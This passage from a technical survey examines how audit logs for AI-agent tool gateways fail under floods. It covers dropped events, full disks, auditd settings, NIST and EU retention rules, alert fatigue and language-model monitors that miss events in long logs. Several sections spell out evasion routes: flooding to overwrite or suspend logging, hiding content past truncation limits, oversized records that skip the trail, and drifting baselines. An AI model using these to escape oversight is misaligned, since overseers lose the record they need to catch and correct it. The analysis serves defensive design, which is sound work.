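Gandhi and colleagues' OmniLog places every event in protected memory before the system call may proceed. OmniLog's mean overhead was 3.2 percent on Arm processors and 3.6 percent on x86 processors, but the system depends on trusted software that runs with higher privileges than the operating system. The researchers note that operators usually limit auditing overhead by recording fewer kinds of event. They compared seven sets of audit rules, from security standards, a commercial product and academic papers, with 164 published exploits of the Linux kernel. The best set covered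 an average of only 15.4 percent of an exploit's system calls. Events that the rules exclude never reach a queue, so counts of dropped events don't include them.

#### Isolation after NODROP

Zhao and colleagues criticize NODROP for needing specialized hardware and for the delay caused by writing events synchronously. Jiang and colleagues note that several processor makers besides Intel offer similar memory protection, so the hardware requirement may matter less in future. A more serious weakness is that the claim that NODROP loses no events rests on its developers' own tests. Neither Sekar and colleagues nor Houssel and colleagues tested NODROP, and Zhao and colleagues compared its overhead with Nitro's but left it out of their measurements of lost events.

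Other work on isolation limits recording to chosen containers, which are packages that let applications run separately on the same machine. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* presents saBPF, which lets an operator attach auditing to individual containers instead of the whole machine. Linux can now do something similar. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and recorded only one. In the workload that started many processes, overhead was 0.45 percent when the kernel ignored the other container from the outset, 0.85 percent when the capture code checked each event's origin, and 1.66 percent when a program sorted the events afterwards. Ignoring a container stops it from adding to the collector's load, but this does not help when the operator needs records from every container, as a gateway does from every agent.

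### What charging agents for their records would require

The experiments apply directly to agents that run commands on a machine, since a single command can produce a huge number of system calls. When Sekar and colleagues compiled the Linux kernel, the job made 27 million system calls, and Sysdig's record of them took up 5 gigabytes. An agent could start the same job with one tool call. The gateway would log a single event, but a collector on the machine would have to handle all 27 million, so a limit on tool calls would not protect the collector.

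Waiting for each record to be saved is much less disruptive for tool calls at the gateway than for system calls. Tool calls are far less frequent, and many take long enough that a delay of a few milliseconds, like the one Nian and colleagues measured for signing records, makes little difference.

A gateway must identify which agent produced each record before it can count that record against the agent. A kernel can always identify the thread that made a system call, but a gateway has only the credential that came with a request. It cannot distinguish agents that share a credential, and it cannot attribute a request with an invalid credential to any agent.

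Each agent would also need its own buffer. At 440 bytes an event, the size of OpenPort's example event, a 1,024-event buffer would take about 450 kilobytes. Full buffers for 10,000 agents would take 4.5 gigabytes, so a gateway with many agents would need smaller buffers or a limit on their total size.

NODROP processes events using the processor time of the thread that caused them. This is harder to do in a gateway, which processes events on its own server while the agent runs somewhere else. Moving the processing into the agent's software would expose the record to a compromised agent, and NODROP's protections work only where the operator controls the kernel. The gateway would instead have to measure how much processing and storage each agent's events use, and stop accepting calls from an agent that had used up its share.

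A paused thread can't make another system call, but an agent that is kept waiting for a reply may give up and send the request again. Without a limit on each agent's unfinished calls, the delay could create more records.

#### Shared gateways, remote sinks and cooperating agents

Installing NODROP on the gateway's server would not isolate the agents from one another, because the operating system can distinguish only the gateway's threads. If one thread serves several agents in turn, a flooding agent can nearly fill that thread's buffer, and the next agent's request may have to wait while the thread processes the flooding agent's events.

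NODROP shares out processor time and buffers but not the capacity of a remote sink. Jiang and colleagues assume that events are stored and transmitted reliably. Suppose a sink accepts 1,000 events a second, 99 agents produce 5 a second each, and one agent produces 5,000. A shared queue that drops events would lose about 82 percent of the total, including events from the quiet agents. If the gateway instead kept a queue for each agent and sent events from each in turn, the 99 quiet agents would send all 495 of their events each second. The noisy agent would send 505 a second, and the rest of its events would wait in its queue. If the sink stopped accepting events, however, all 100 queues would eventually fill.

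Even this arrangement fails if the noisy agent can start others. Suppose it divides its 5,000 events a second among 1,000 new agents, each producing 5 a second, the same as each quiet agent. An equal share of the sink is then 0.91 events a second, so the original 99 agents slow to less than a fifth of their normal rate. On a single machine, a control group can cap the total processor time of many processes, but a gateway has no such grouping unless its operator creates one. The gateway would have to count the new agents' records against the account that started them, which requires a reliable record of which agent started which.

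Counting logging work against an agent's resource share gives limited protection when the flood comes from prompt injection, because that share belongs to the agent's legitimate owner. If the owner's other agents draw on the same share, the flood slows them too. Jiang and colleagues accept a similar limit in NODROP, where an attacker who takes over a process can still slow that process down.

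## How storage runs out, and what systems do then

A flood of records can fill the disk even when the gateway loses no events in its queue. When Jiang and colleagues tested NODROP, they set this problem aside by assuming reliable storage. How soon the disk fills depends on the number of records, their size and how long the operator has to keep them.

### How much space the records need

If a gateway writes *N* records a day of *b* bytes each and the operator keeps them for *D* days, the records take up *N* × *b* × *D* bytes. Search indexes add some fraction *i* to this, and the operator may keep *k* copies, so the total is

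*S* = *N* × *b* × *D* × (1 + *i*) × *k*

Suppose a gateway accepts up to 240 calls a minute from each credential and writes one record per call. An agent that uses its whole allowance leaves 345,600 records a day. Before indexes and extra copies, they need the following space (1 KB is 1,000 bytes here, and six months is 183 days):

| Size of each record | Space per day | Space over six months |
|---|---|---|
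| 175 bytes | 60 MB | 11 GB |
| 440 bytes | 152 MB | 28 GB |
| 1 KB | 346 MB | 63 GB |
| 16 KB | 5.5 GB | 1 TB |
| 64 KB | 22 GB | 4 TB |
| 256 KB | 88 GB | 16 TB |

The 440-byte record is the OpenPort example, and 16 KB is the cap that *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* recommends. The two largest sizes come from *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a common format for agent logs. It advises keeping records within 64 KB and requires validators, the programs that check records, to reject any above 256 KB. Sharif submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual, and it is not an adopted standard. The smallest size is an average from a real log. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) reports that 86 events from a project with four coding agents took up about 15 KB, but that log covers steps such as claiming and completing a task, not every tool call.

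If indexes add 30 percent and the operator keeps two copies, records from this single credential will take up 10.5 TB over six months at 64 KB each, or 164 GB at 1 KB each.

Most agents would use far less storage. Sharif estimates that a "high-activity agent" leaves 10,000 records a day, which take up 10 to 20 MB, or 3.6 to 7.2 GB a year. The agent in the example above reaches 10,000 records in 42 minutes. An operator who buys storage for typical use can therefore run out of space because of a credential that never exceeds its limit.

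The estimate of one record per call may also be too low. In Sharif's draft format, a tool call and its response are separate records. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft also calls for one record before and one after any action that changes outside data. Its worked example, a session that checks a sanctions list and then sends £500, contains two tool calls and six records.

### Why the size of a record matters as much as the count

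If an agent's records grow from 1 KB to 64 KB, it can stay within its limit of 240 calls a minute and still use as much space as an agent making 15,360 calls a minute with 1 KB records. This can happen without any attack if the gateway logs tool outputs and a search tool returns a very long page. Even whoever wrote the page then has some influence over how fast the disk fills.

A cap on record size limits worst-case storage use. Sharif estimates that a record takes 500 to 800 bytes with only the mandatory fields and 800 to 2,000 bytes with optional fields. A 64 KB cap is therefore at least 32 times the normal size of a record. Lowering the cap to 4 KB would reduce the six-month worst case from 4 TB to about 250 GB.

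The gateway also needs a safe way to handle records above the cap. If it carries out a call and the sink then rejects the record, an agent can keep an action out of the trail by making the record too long. Sharif's draft forbids gaps in a session's records and requires an error record when the system cannot produce the normal one. Its only example is a crash, so an implementer could easily overlook rejected records. A safer gateway checks the record's size before it carries out the call, and either refuses the call or shortens the long fields. Shortening removes the end of a field, so an agent that knows the limit can put the incriminating part there.

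#### Hashes in place of content

Sharif's draft avoids most long fields by banning raw inputs and outputs from audit records and requiring hashes of a tool's parameters and response instead. A hash is a short value computed from the content. The draft uses SHA-256, which gives 64 characters whether the input is a word or a gigabyte, and in practice gives different results for different inputs.

An investigator who finds the original elsewhere can use the hash to confirm that it is what the agent sent, but without the original the hash is almost useless. In the draft's example, the record of the £500 payment contains the tool's name and a hash of its parameters, but no payee. The amount appears only in an optional cost field of an earlier record. If a rule forbade payments to a certain account, nobody could tell from this trail whether the agent had broken it. Nian and colleagues proved that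 this problem arises for any missing field. The gateway can avoid it by storing the few fields its rules depend on as readable text and hashing the rest, which might add a hundred bytes to a record.

#### Separate storage and compression

Sharif allows implementers to keep raw data for debugging, but only in a separate payload store with its own access controls, linked to the audit trail by the record's identifier. A flood of long arguments then fills the payload store, while the small audit records still fit on their own disk. The payload store needs its own limit, because 240 outputs of 1 MB a minute come to 346 GB a day. Once the store has deleted or refused a payload, investigators have only a hash, with no data to check against it. Storing identical payloads only once helps when a faulty loop reads the same file 10,000 times, but an attacker can defeat this by changing one character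 each time.

Compression saves space without losing evidence. Sharif gives typical compression ratios of 5:1 to 10:1 for archived logs, which would shrink 4 TB to between 0.4 and 0.8 TB. Operators shouldn't rely on these ratios during an attack, because the attacker may fill the records with random text, which compresses poorly. Short records in this format are also hard to compress because they consist largely of hashes and random identifiers, and a SHA-256 hash written as 64 characters cannot shrink below half its length.

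Operators can also record fewer types of event. Between his two case studies, dos Santos Filho cut the number of event types from 15 to 5, reasoning that readers can infer internal steps, such as writing a file, from the events around them. The log shrank from 5.4 events per task to about 2.9 per completed task. But the inference holds only if the software worked as designed. A file write that failed or happened at the wrong time might leave the same log as a normal one.

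### How Linux responds when the disk fills

Linux Audit has settings for most possible responses to a full disk. The kernel creates audit records and queues them, and a background program called auditd writes them to disk. Grubb (2013), in *What constitutes -f failure?*, explained that the kernel's failure setting covers only the kernel, and that auditd's own settings control what happens after errors in auditd. Setting the kernel to stop the machine on failure therefore does not set the machine to stop when the disk is full.

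According to Ubuntu's manual page for auditd's configuration, the program responds at three levels of free space, and administrators choose the response at each. `space_left` is an early warning, `admin_space_left` is the last chance to act, and `disk_full_action` applies when no space is left. At the first two levels, auditd carries out the chosen action only once, unless that action is log rotation, so an administrator who misses the warning email doesn't get another.

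The early warning has to leave enough time for someone to respond. A flood of 5,000 events a second, at 440 bytes each, writes 2.2 MB a second. On a 500 GB disk, a warning at 5 percent free space comes a little over three hours before the disk fills. If nobody reads email for eight hours overnight, `space_left` has to be at least 63 GB.

Ubuntu's page suggests giving the log its own partition where the audit trail is essential, so that no other program can use up its space. This is particularly important for agents, because an agent that can write files to the log's partition can fill it with a few large files while generating hardly any audit records. A limit on records would not prevent that.

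#### Overwriting old records or stopping

With the `rotate` action, auditd deletes its oldest log file to make room. Suppose a gateway does the same with ten files of 100 MB. At ten 440-byte events a second, the files hold more than two and a half days of history. A flood of 5,000 events a second would replace that history in under eight minutes. A single credential making 240 calls a minute could replace it in 65 minutes if each call wrote a 64 KB record. An attacker can therefore erase evidence of an earlier action without permission to delete anything, although the records of the flood remain and can be traced to the credential that caused it.

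The `suspend` action keeps auditd running but stops it writing to disk. Programs carry on as normal, and the old records are safe. An attacker can therefore fill the disk first and then act without being recorded, whereas with a rotating log they would act first and then flood the log to overwrite the evidence. Suspending helps an attacker more than any other response, because nothing limits how much they can do before someone restores logging.

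The kernel also has a silent mode, in which it skips the record and continues without reporting anything, according to the Linux manual page *audit_set_failure(3)*. The default mode sends the record to the general system log, which doesn't help if that log is on the same full disk. The kernel counts lost records, but according to Ubuntu's manual page for `auditctl`, the program that configures the kernel's audit system, the count covers records discarded because the kernel's queue overflowed. It presumably leaves out records that auditd received but did not write.

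#### Moving records or delaying requests

Moving old logs to another machine preserves them and frees the local disk. In auditd, the `keep_logs` action prevents overwriting, and an administrator's script can archive the files. The archive may also fill up, or if it can grow without limit, an attacker can run up the storage bill. A failed connection to the archive also helps an attacker, because the local disk then has to hold all the logs.

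Transferring the logs can also lose records. If auditd runs a script each time a log file reaches its maximum size, it stops logging until the script finishes, and records accumulate in the kernel. The kernel's queue holds 64 records by default, so a flood of 5,000 a second fills it in 13 milliseconds. Programs that forward events as they arrive receive them from another queue, which holds 2,000. If a forwarding program handles 1,000 a second, the same flood overflows that queue after half a second, leaving the remote copy incomplete even if the local log is complete.

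When its queue is full, the kernel can also make programs wait so that auditd can catch up. By default it waits 60 seconds before trying to send more events, according to Arch Linux's *AUDIT_SET_BACKLOG_WAIT_TIME(3)*. Waiting helps when the disk is slow, but it frees no space when the disk is full. An administrator or an archiving script can free space during the wait, but meanwhile an attacker can hold up everyone else's work.

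The kernel can also limit the number of audit messages per second, though this limit is off by default. If messages exceed the limit, the kernel applies the failure setting. A limit meant to contain a flood can therefore make the kernel skip records or stop the machine, depending on that setting.

#### Halting the system

The kernel's strictest failure mode is a panic, which stops the machine. Ubuntu's `auditctl` page suggests that secure environments will probably want this mode. For systems that must deny access when they cannot keep an audit trail, the `auditd` page recommends responding in stages. It advises sending an email when free space falls to a first threshold, restricting the machine to its console at a second, and applying the same restriction or shutting down when the disk is full. It also recommends writing each record to disk immediately, because under the default setting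 a crash could destroy recent records still in memory.

Halting when storage is full stops an attacker from acting unrecorded, but it also lets them shut down the system. An attacker with only permission to make calls could fill 20 GB of free space in about two and a half hours by generating 2.2 MB of records a second. A gateway can limit the damage by refusing calls from the credential that caused the flood before it refuses everyone's. It also needs space to record what the administrator does to clean up. In auditd, the `admin_space_left` setting serves this purpose, and a gateway can similarly reserve space for records of revocations and approvals.

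### What NIST's controls require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security measures, or controls, for federal agencies and other organizations. In NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, AU-4 deals with storage capacity and AU-5 with failures of logging. The numbers in brackets are enhancements, which an organization can add to the basic control:

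- **AU-4:** allocate enough storage to meet the organization's retention requirements.
- **AU-4(1):** transfer logs to a different system, component or medium at a set frequency.
- **AU-5:** alert named people or roles within a set time if logging fails, and take any further actions the organization has chosen.
- **AU-5(1):** warn when the logs reach a set percentage of storage capacity.
- **AU-5(2):** send real-time alerts for specified failures.
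- **AU-5(3):** reject or delay network traffic above thresholds that reflect the limits of log storage.
- **AU-5(4):** shut down fully or partly, or continue with reduced functions, after specified failures, unless another means of logging exists.
- **AU-5(5):** provide another means of logging if the main one fails.

These controls leave almost every important choice to the organization. NIST counts a full log store as a failure under AU-5, and its examples of further actions are overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system, and stopping the generation of records. An organization may also decide to do nothing beyond sending the alert. Two gateways can therefore both comply with AU-5 when one stops all tool calls once its disk is full and the other continues making them without recording them. A claim of compliance is informative only if it comes with the chosen actions and time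 limits.

The warning percentage in AU-5(1) needs to be chosen as carefully as auditd's early warning threshold. A 4 TB store that triggers a warning at 75% full has 1 TB left. One credential writing 22 GB a day would fill that in about 45 days, but a hundred credentials writing at the same rate would fill it in about 11 hours.

AU-5(3) comes closest to a defence against flooding, because it acts on incoming traffic before the disk is full. It does not require separate thresholds for each source, so a gateway that applied it to total traffic would also delay or reject calls from agents that had not contributed to the flood. AU-5(5) is useful because NIST allows the alternative log to do only part of what the main log does, so a small second store that accepts only the most important events would qualify.

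NIST published this revision in 2020, when few organizations had agents that called tools. It has since proposed control overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system, including single-agent and multi-agent systems.

### What EU law requires operators to keep

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets minimum logging and retention duties for high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only matches invoices to payments would probably not count as high-risk.

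Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, to keep the automatically generated logs that it controls. It must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, the organization that uses the system.

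These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Sharif's draft, although dated 19 August 2026, still gives the original date. It also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26. It recommends keeping logs from high-risk systems for 12 months, which would raise the 4 TB in the earlier example to 8 TB.

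#### Why a minimum period makes a flood harder to handle

Articles 19 and 26 make no exception for floods. Suppose an operator normally stores 100,000 events a day at 440 bytes each, or 44 MB. Six months of events take up 8 GB of the operator's 20 GB disk. A flood of 5,000 events a second fills the remaining 12 GB in about an hour and a half. The operator can delete the events that pass the six-month mark that day, but this frees only 44 MB, which the flood fills in 20 seconds.

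The same minimum retention period applies to the flood's records. A flood that lasts a day leaves 190 GB that the operator may have to keep for six months.

Deleting newer records to make room would probably breach the retention duty, so automatic overwriting is a poor choice for these systems. A system designed to stop recording when its disk is full would be hard to reconcile with Article 12. The articles set how long to keep logs but not where, so operators can still compress them or move them elsewhere. Operators can also slow or refuse new calls.

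The Act appears to give operators more freedom in choosing what to record than in deleting records afterwards. Article 12 concerns relevant events, so a gateway could probably write one record that an agent polled a draft's status 10,000 times in an hour. If it writes 10,000 separate records instead, the six-month minimum retention period may apply to each of them. Operators therefore need to decide which repeated events to merge before a flood begins.

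## How security signals are hidden in a complete log

An audit trail can contain every event and still fail to expose an attack. Suppose an agent makes 345,600 calls in a day, the most that a limit of 240 a minute allows, and ten of them copy customer records that the agent has no reason to read. The gateway stores every event intact, but the other 345,590 mask those ten, and nobody notices them until a customer complains.

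Masking has three main causes. A detector may raise so many false alarms that the real ones don't stand out. Reviewers may run out of time to check every alarm, even if most deserve attention. An automated monitor, such as a language model that reads the log, may miss an event because the log is too long for it to process reliably. Events that a full queue discards before storage are a separate problem.

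### How many alarms are real

Suppose a detector checks *M* malicious calls and *N* benign ones. It flags a fraction *D* of the malicious calls (its detection rate) and a fraction *F* of the benign calls (its false-positive rate). It therefore raises *DM* real alarms and *FN* false ones, and the share of alarms that are real is

*DM* / (*DM* + *FN*)

If *p* is the base rate, the fraction of all calls that are malicious, the same share is

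*pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

When attacks are rare, almost all alarms are false. The share that are real is close to *pD*/*F*, where *p* is the fraction of calls that are malicious, *D* is the fraction of attacks detected and *F* is the fraction of benign calls wrongly flagged. If one call in 100,000 is malicious, a detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags 1 percent of benign calls will produce about one real alarm in every 1,000. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, credits this argument to Axelsson and describes low base rates as still a primary cause of alert fatigue two decades later.

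AEGIS is a gateway that checks each tool call an agent makes before the call runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) report that it blocked all 48 attacks in their test suite and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 benign calls, or 1.2 percent. At 345,600 calls a day, that rate would produce about 4,150 false alarms daily. If ten of those calls were malicious and AEGIS caught them all, 0.24 percent of its alarms would be real. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.003 percent for half the alarms to be real.

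Six false alarms are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the 500 calls were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4 and 2.6 percent, or 1,500 to 9,000 false alarms a day. The estimate also assumes that the agent's calls resemble the test calls. All six errors were legitimate database queries with "or" conditions, which look like a common way of injecting commands into a database. An agent that runs such queries all day might therefore trigger far more false alarms than one that only reads files.

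Yuan and colleagues suggest an exception for the tools involved. Even if it removed all six false alarms, finding none in 500 calls would still be compatible with a rate of up to 0.6 percent, or about 2,100 false alarms a day at 345,600 daily calls. AEGIS limits each agent to 100 calls a minute, so it would take at least three agents to reach that volume. The detection rate is harder to judge, because the researchers drew the 48 attacks from documented techniques and acknowledge that their rules may miss new variants.

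### What extra benign calls do to the alarms

Extra calls can hide an attack even if the detector works as well as before. In the following table, AEGIS's error rate applies to every call, and the detector always catches the same ten attacks. One reviewer works for eight hours, picking alarms at random and spending three minutes on each, which is enough time to review 160 alarms.

| Benign calls a day | False alarms | Real share of alarms | Chance of reviewing at least one real alarm |
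|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 120 | 7.7% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 0.83% | 76% |
| 345,600 | 4,147 | 0.24% | 32% |
| 3,456,000 | 41,472 | 0.024% | 4% |

Calls that the detector tends to misjudge cause many more false alarms. If the detector flagged every query with an "or" condition, an agent making 240 such queries a minute would trigger a day's worth of false alarms in 17 minutes.

Some detectors derive a baseline from past activity, which extra calls can shift. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when an agent's daily call count exceeds 1.5 times its average over the previous seven days. If the count grows by 5 percent a day, it stays at about 1.2 times that average. It can rise almost nineteenfold in 60 days without an alarm, and a burst that would once have stood out is then small compared with the average. Legitimate growth can hide a burst in the same way.

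A queue of calls waiting for approval fills quickly because people review calls slowly. AEGIS limits this by pausing an agent while its call is on hold, so each agent can have only one call in the queue. But a held call times out after five minutes. If 20 agents have calls held at the same moment, a reviewer who needs three minutes per call can decide only one before the rest time out. If a monitor raises alarms without pausing the agent, a single agent can fill the queue.

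### How many alarms people can handle

Security teams already receive more alerts than they can investigate. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 report by the security vendor Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not act on 67 percent of them and considered 83 percent false. These figures are old and come from a vendor that sells products for this problem, but they give a sense of scale. In the AEGIS example, a single busy credential would produce almost as many alerts.

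True attacks can be a very small share of security alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a study of a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 percent, or about 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49 percent correctly matched the activity they were meant to find, but that activity had a business justification. More accurate matching would not remove those alerts, because telling them from attacks requires knowledge of the business.

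The table above probably overstates reviewers' reliability, since it assumes they judge the 160th alarm as well as the first. According to *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, overloading people's working memory makes their processing collapse, not just slow down. Analysts also learn to ignore whole classes of alert that usually have a harmless local explanation. If an attack triggers an alert in one of those classes, the chance of detection may be close to zero, even if the analyst has time to look.

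#### Ranking alarms instead of reading them all

Teams can make better use of limited time by reviewing the most suspicious alerts first. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen et al., 2026) tested simple ranking rules on eight sets of alerts from one company and four simulated networks. The study measured how often a randomly chosen real alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one. Random order would score 0.5 and perfect order 1.

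Ranking by the severity written into each detection rule averaged 0.72. Counting how many different rules had fired for the same machine or address within an hour averaged 0.87. The best approach combined this count with severity and three other signals: the number of nearby alerts, the rarity of the alert type, and whether it recurred at regular intervals. It averaged 0.92 on data not used to set its weights.

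If these averages held for the 4,150 false alarms in the AEGIS example, about 1,160 of them would rank above a typical real alarm when sorted by severity, and about 330 when sorted by the combined method. Even 330 alarms would take the reviewer in the table more than two days to check.

The combined method also uses alerts that arrive after the one it is ranking. With only earlier alerts, as in live monitoring, its average fell to 0.75, barely better than severity alone. A team could wait half an hour before ranking, but that delay would suit an investigation better than a decision on whether to block a call.

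Uetz and colleagues note that a misconfiguration can cause a huge number of alerts but usually triggers only one or two rules. Ranking by the number of different rules triggered therefore resists a repetitive flood, whereas ranking by total alerts puts the flood at the top of the list, above a single alert from a quiet agent. Rarity was unreliable by itself, with averages between 0.31 and 0.48. It sometimes ranked nearly all real alerts below the false ones, probably because the attacks produced many similar alerts. None of the data came from tool-calling agents, and four of the eight datasets covered less than two hours.

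#### Exclusions that outlast the flood

Operators often respond to false alarms by adding an exclusion, a condition under which a detection rule no longer fires. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7 percent were still in force after three years. A few days of false alarms can therefore leave a blind spot that lasts for years. The study covers a public collection, so individual companies may review their exclusions more often.

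An attacker without special privileges could also exploit 64.1 percent of the exclusions based on a file path by giving a program the right filename. An agent gateway could repeat this mistake by excluding events by their `user_agent` field, which the client fills in. Excluding them by `key_id` is safer because the gateway checks the credential, and an expiry date would force someone to reconsider the exclusion.

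### How well language models read long logs

A language model can read far more than a person, but its accuracy often falls as the log grows. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the logs of failed agent runs and asked them to find the earliest mistake responsible for the failure. On customer-service tasks, whose logs averaged 29 steps, the models found the right step in 42 to 53 percent of runs. On programming tasks, whose logs averaged 120 steps, they found it in 7 to 17 percent.

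The programming tasks were also harder to judge, and the human annotators agreed less often about them, so length does not explain the whole difference. Long logs also contain more distractions. In a sample of 50 failed runs from other benchmarks, Qi and colleagues counted an average of 7.6 mistakes per run, most of which the agent later repaired. A reader had to find the mistake that mattered among several that looked equally suspicious.

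Other recent studies found similar declines:

- *DeFA* (2026), a method for tracing failures, found the right step in 45.8 percent of runs with 11 to 32 steps and 17.2 percent of runs with 33 to 130 steps.
- In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at locating the first error in the longest quarter of runs.
- *StepShield* (2026) tested how early monitors flag agents that go rogue. A language model's score fell from 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20.

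*Who Broke the System?* (2026), which tested a small model, Qwen-7B, found no clear relationship between log length and accuracy in one dataset, although very long logs were difficult in another. Most of these studies measure debugging, where the reader already knows that something went wrong. A security monitor usually has to first decide whether anything went wrong, with far more harmless runs to compare. Newer models may do better, but none of these studies tested a log of hundreds of thousands of events.

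Giving a monitoring model more of the log does not always help. In *StepShield*, the monitor scored 0.52 with only the current step, 0.59 with the previous five steps as well, and 0.55 with the entire history. With a short window, the monitor attends better to recent events but cannot connect a deletion with a denial a hundred steps earlier.

#### When the log exceeds the reading limit

A monitor with a fixed reading limit may miss the important event. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested two models on twelve real agent logs totalling 112 megabytes. Given only the last 100,000 characters of each log, the larger model answered 48 percent of monitoring questions correctly. It did well on questions about the user's latest request, which was usually near the end, but badly on questions about which files the agent had touched during the whole run.

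A monitor limited to 100,000 characters of log can process about 227 events at 440 characters each. If an agent makes 240 calls a minute, those events cover only 57 seconds of its activity, even though the log is complete.

AEGIS handles its reading limit more safely. It extracts up to 10,000 pieces of text from a call's arguments and treats the call as suspicious if there are more. This causes some false alarms, but it prevents an agent from hiding text beyond that limit. A log monitor could likewise report which part of the log it has not read.

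Summarizing the log with ordinary software can also help. Pakhomov and Nijkamp wrote a program that reads the log as it grows and keeps a compact list of files, tools, errors and unfinished calls. With that list, the larger model answered 87 percent of questions correctly and used about a fourteenth as much text. A smaller model reached 85 percent. But the researchers designed the questions and the list together, so the results are little evidence of how well the method handles events that nobody thought to include, which may include an unexpected attack.

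### What investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to read

Agents can leave a large volume of records. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined records of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

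One person would need 194 hours to look at 70,000 messages and files for ten seconds each. Three investigators had six days on site, or 144 hours in total if each worked eight hours a day. A transcript of a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words and would take another 50 hours to read at normal speed.

The investigators first joined 1.2 million message entries, most of them fragments of files, into about 70,000 items. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, analyse the messages and transcripts and select passages for people to check. This used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free.

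The selection made the work possible but introduced errors. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which shows that a summary can also be too long to read. The analysis was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. People spot-checked what they could, but METR acknowledges that they had to rely substantially on the agents' judgment.

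### Making the log readable without hiding rare events

The following defences change what readers see but leave the stored events intact. A gateway can also merge records of refused calls before storing them, but readers then can't recover the originals.

#### Merging repeated events

A log viewer can replace repeated events with one line that gives their number and shows the first and last in full. If it groups events by credential, action, status and reason code, 10,000 identical denials take up one line. The count shows how large the flood was, and the first and last events show when it began and ended.

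Grouping can hide a signal when events in the same group differ in a field the viewer ignores. Suppose 9,999 of the denials concern one customer's records and one concerns another's. The reader will not see the exception unless it comes first or last. In OpenPort's minimum event, the difference would not show at all. Grouping by every field would merge nothing, because each request has its own identifier. A better summary also counts the different values in important fields, so that a reader who sees "10,000 denials, 2 customers" has a reason to open the group.

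Merging can also hide the order of events. A reader who sees "40 attempts to send an email, 1 approval" cannot tell whether the agent kept trying after the approval. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested summaries that keep exact counts and sums. These helped agents with tasks that needed a running total, but not when the answer depended on order. A viewer can preserve the order by starting a new group whenever the agent does something different. An agent that alternates between two actions would then produce a new group with every call, so the viewer also needs to recognize repeated patterns.

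#### Comparing agents with their own past

If each agent has its own baseline, a busy agent's activity can't make an unusual burst from a quiet agent look normal. But a new agent has no history, and a change of model can make an established agent's history misleading. Baselines, like per-agent queues, are also weaker when agents share credentials or start other agents. To limit gradual drift in the baseline, an operator can add a fixed ceiling or require a person to approve large changes.

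#### Looking for sequences

Some attacks are visible only as a combination of ordinary events. In Nian and colleagues' email example, a rule could look for the combination of a denial, an altered retry and an approval. Sigma, the format used in SigmaHQ, originally supported only rules that check each record by itself, and didn't add rules for correlating records until 2024.

The monitor has to keep the first event in memory until the others arrive. If it keeps only the last 1,000 events, an agent making 240 calls a minute can displace the denial in just over four minutes. Keeping events for a fixed time avoids this but requires more memory during a flood. If the monitor instead keeps a short history for each open draft, unrelated calls cannot displace that history. The monitor will still miss sequences that nobody has described and those that an agent splits across several drafts.

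#### Raising an alarm about volume

The monitor should report a flood even if the individual events look harmless, and a simple count can detect one. It should open one alarm for the whole flood and update it, since a new alarm every minute would add to the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's detectors found all 48 problems planted in artificial logs with no false alarms, but on real work their threshold for excessive tool calls also flagged agents that were legitimately busy. Reviewers can use a volume alarm to decide where to look, but it can't identify the event that matters. It also can't show that events are missing, which requires other checks.

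#### Reviewing a random sample

Random review can uncover problems that no rule covers, and an agent can't predict which events a person will read. But random review is poor at finding rare events. If a reviewer picks 200 of 345,600 events, the chance of including at least one of ten malicious events is about 0.6 percent. A sample of 299 events has a 95 percent chance of including an event type that makes up 1 percent of the log. For a type that occurs once in 100,000 events, the reviewer would need a sample of about 300,000 to have the same chance.

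Sampling is better suited to estimating how often common problems occur. METR's investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action behind each to estimate how much of the activity their transcripts covered. A reviewer can sample ordinary calls in the same way to estimate how often the detector misclassifies them.

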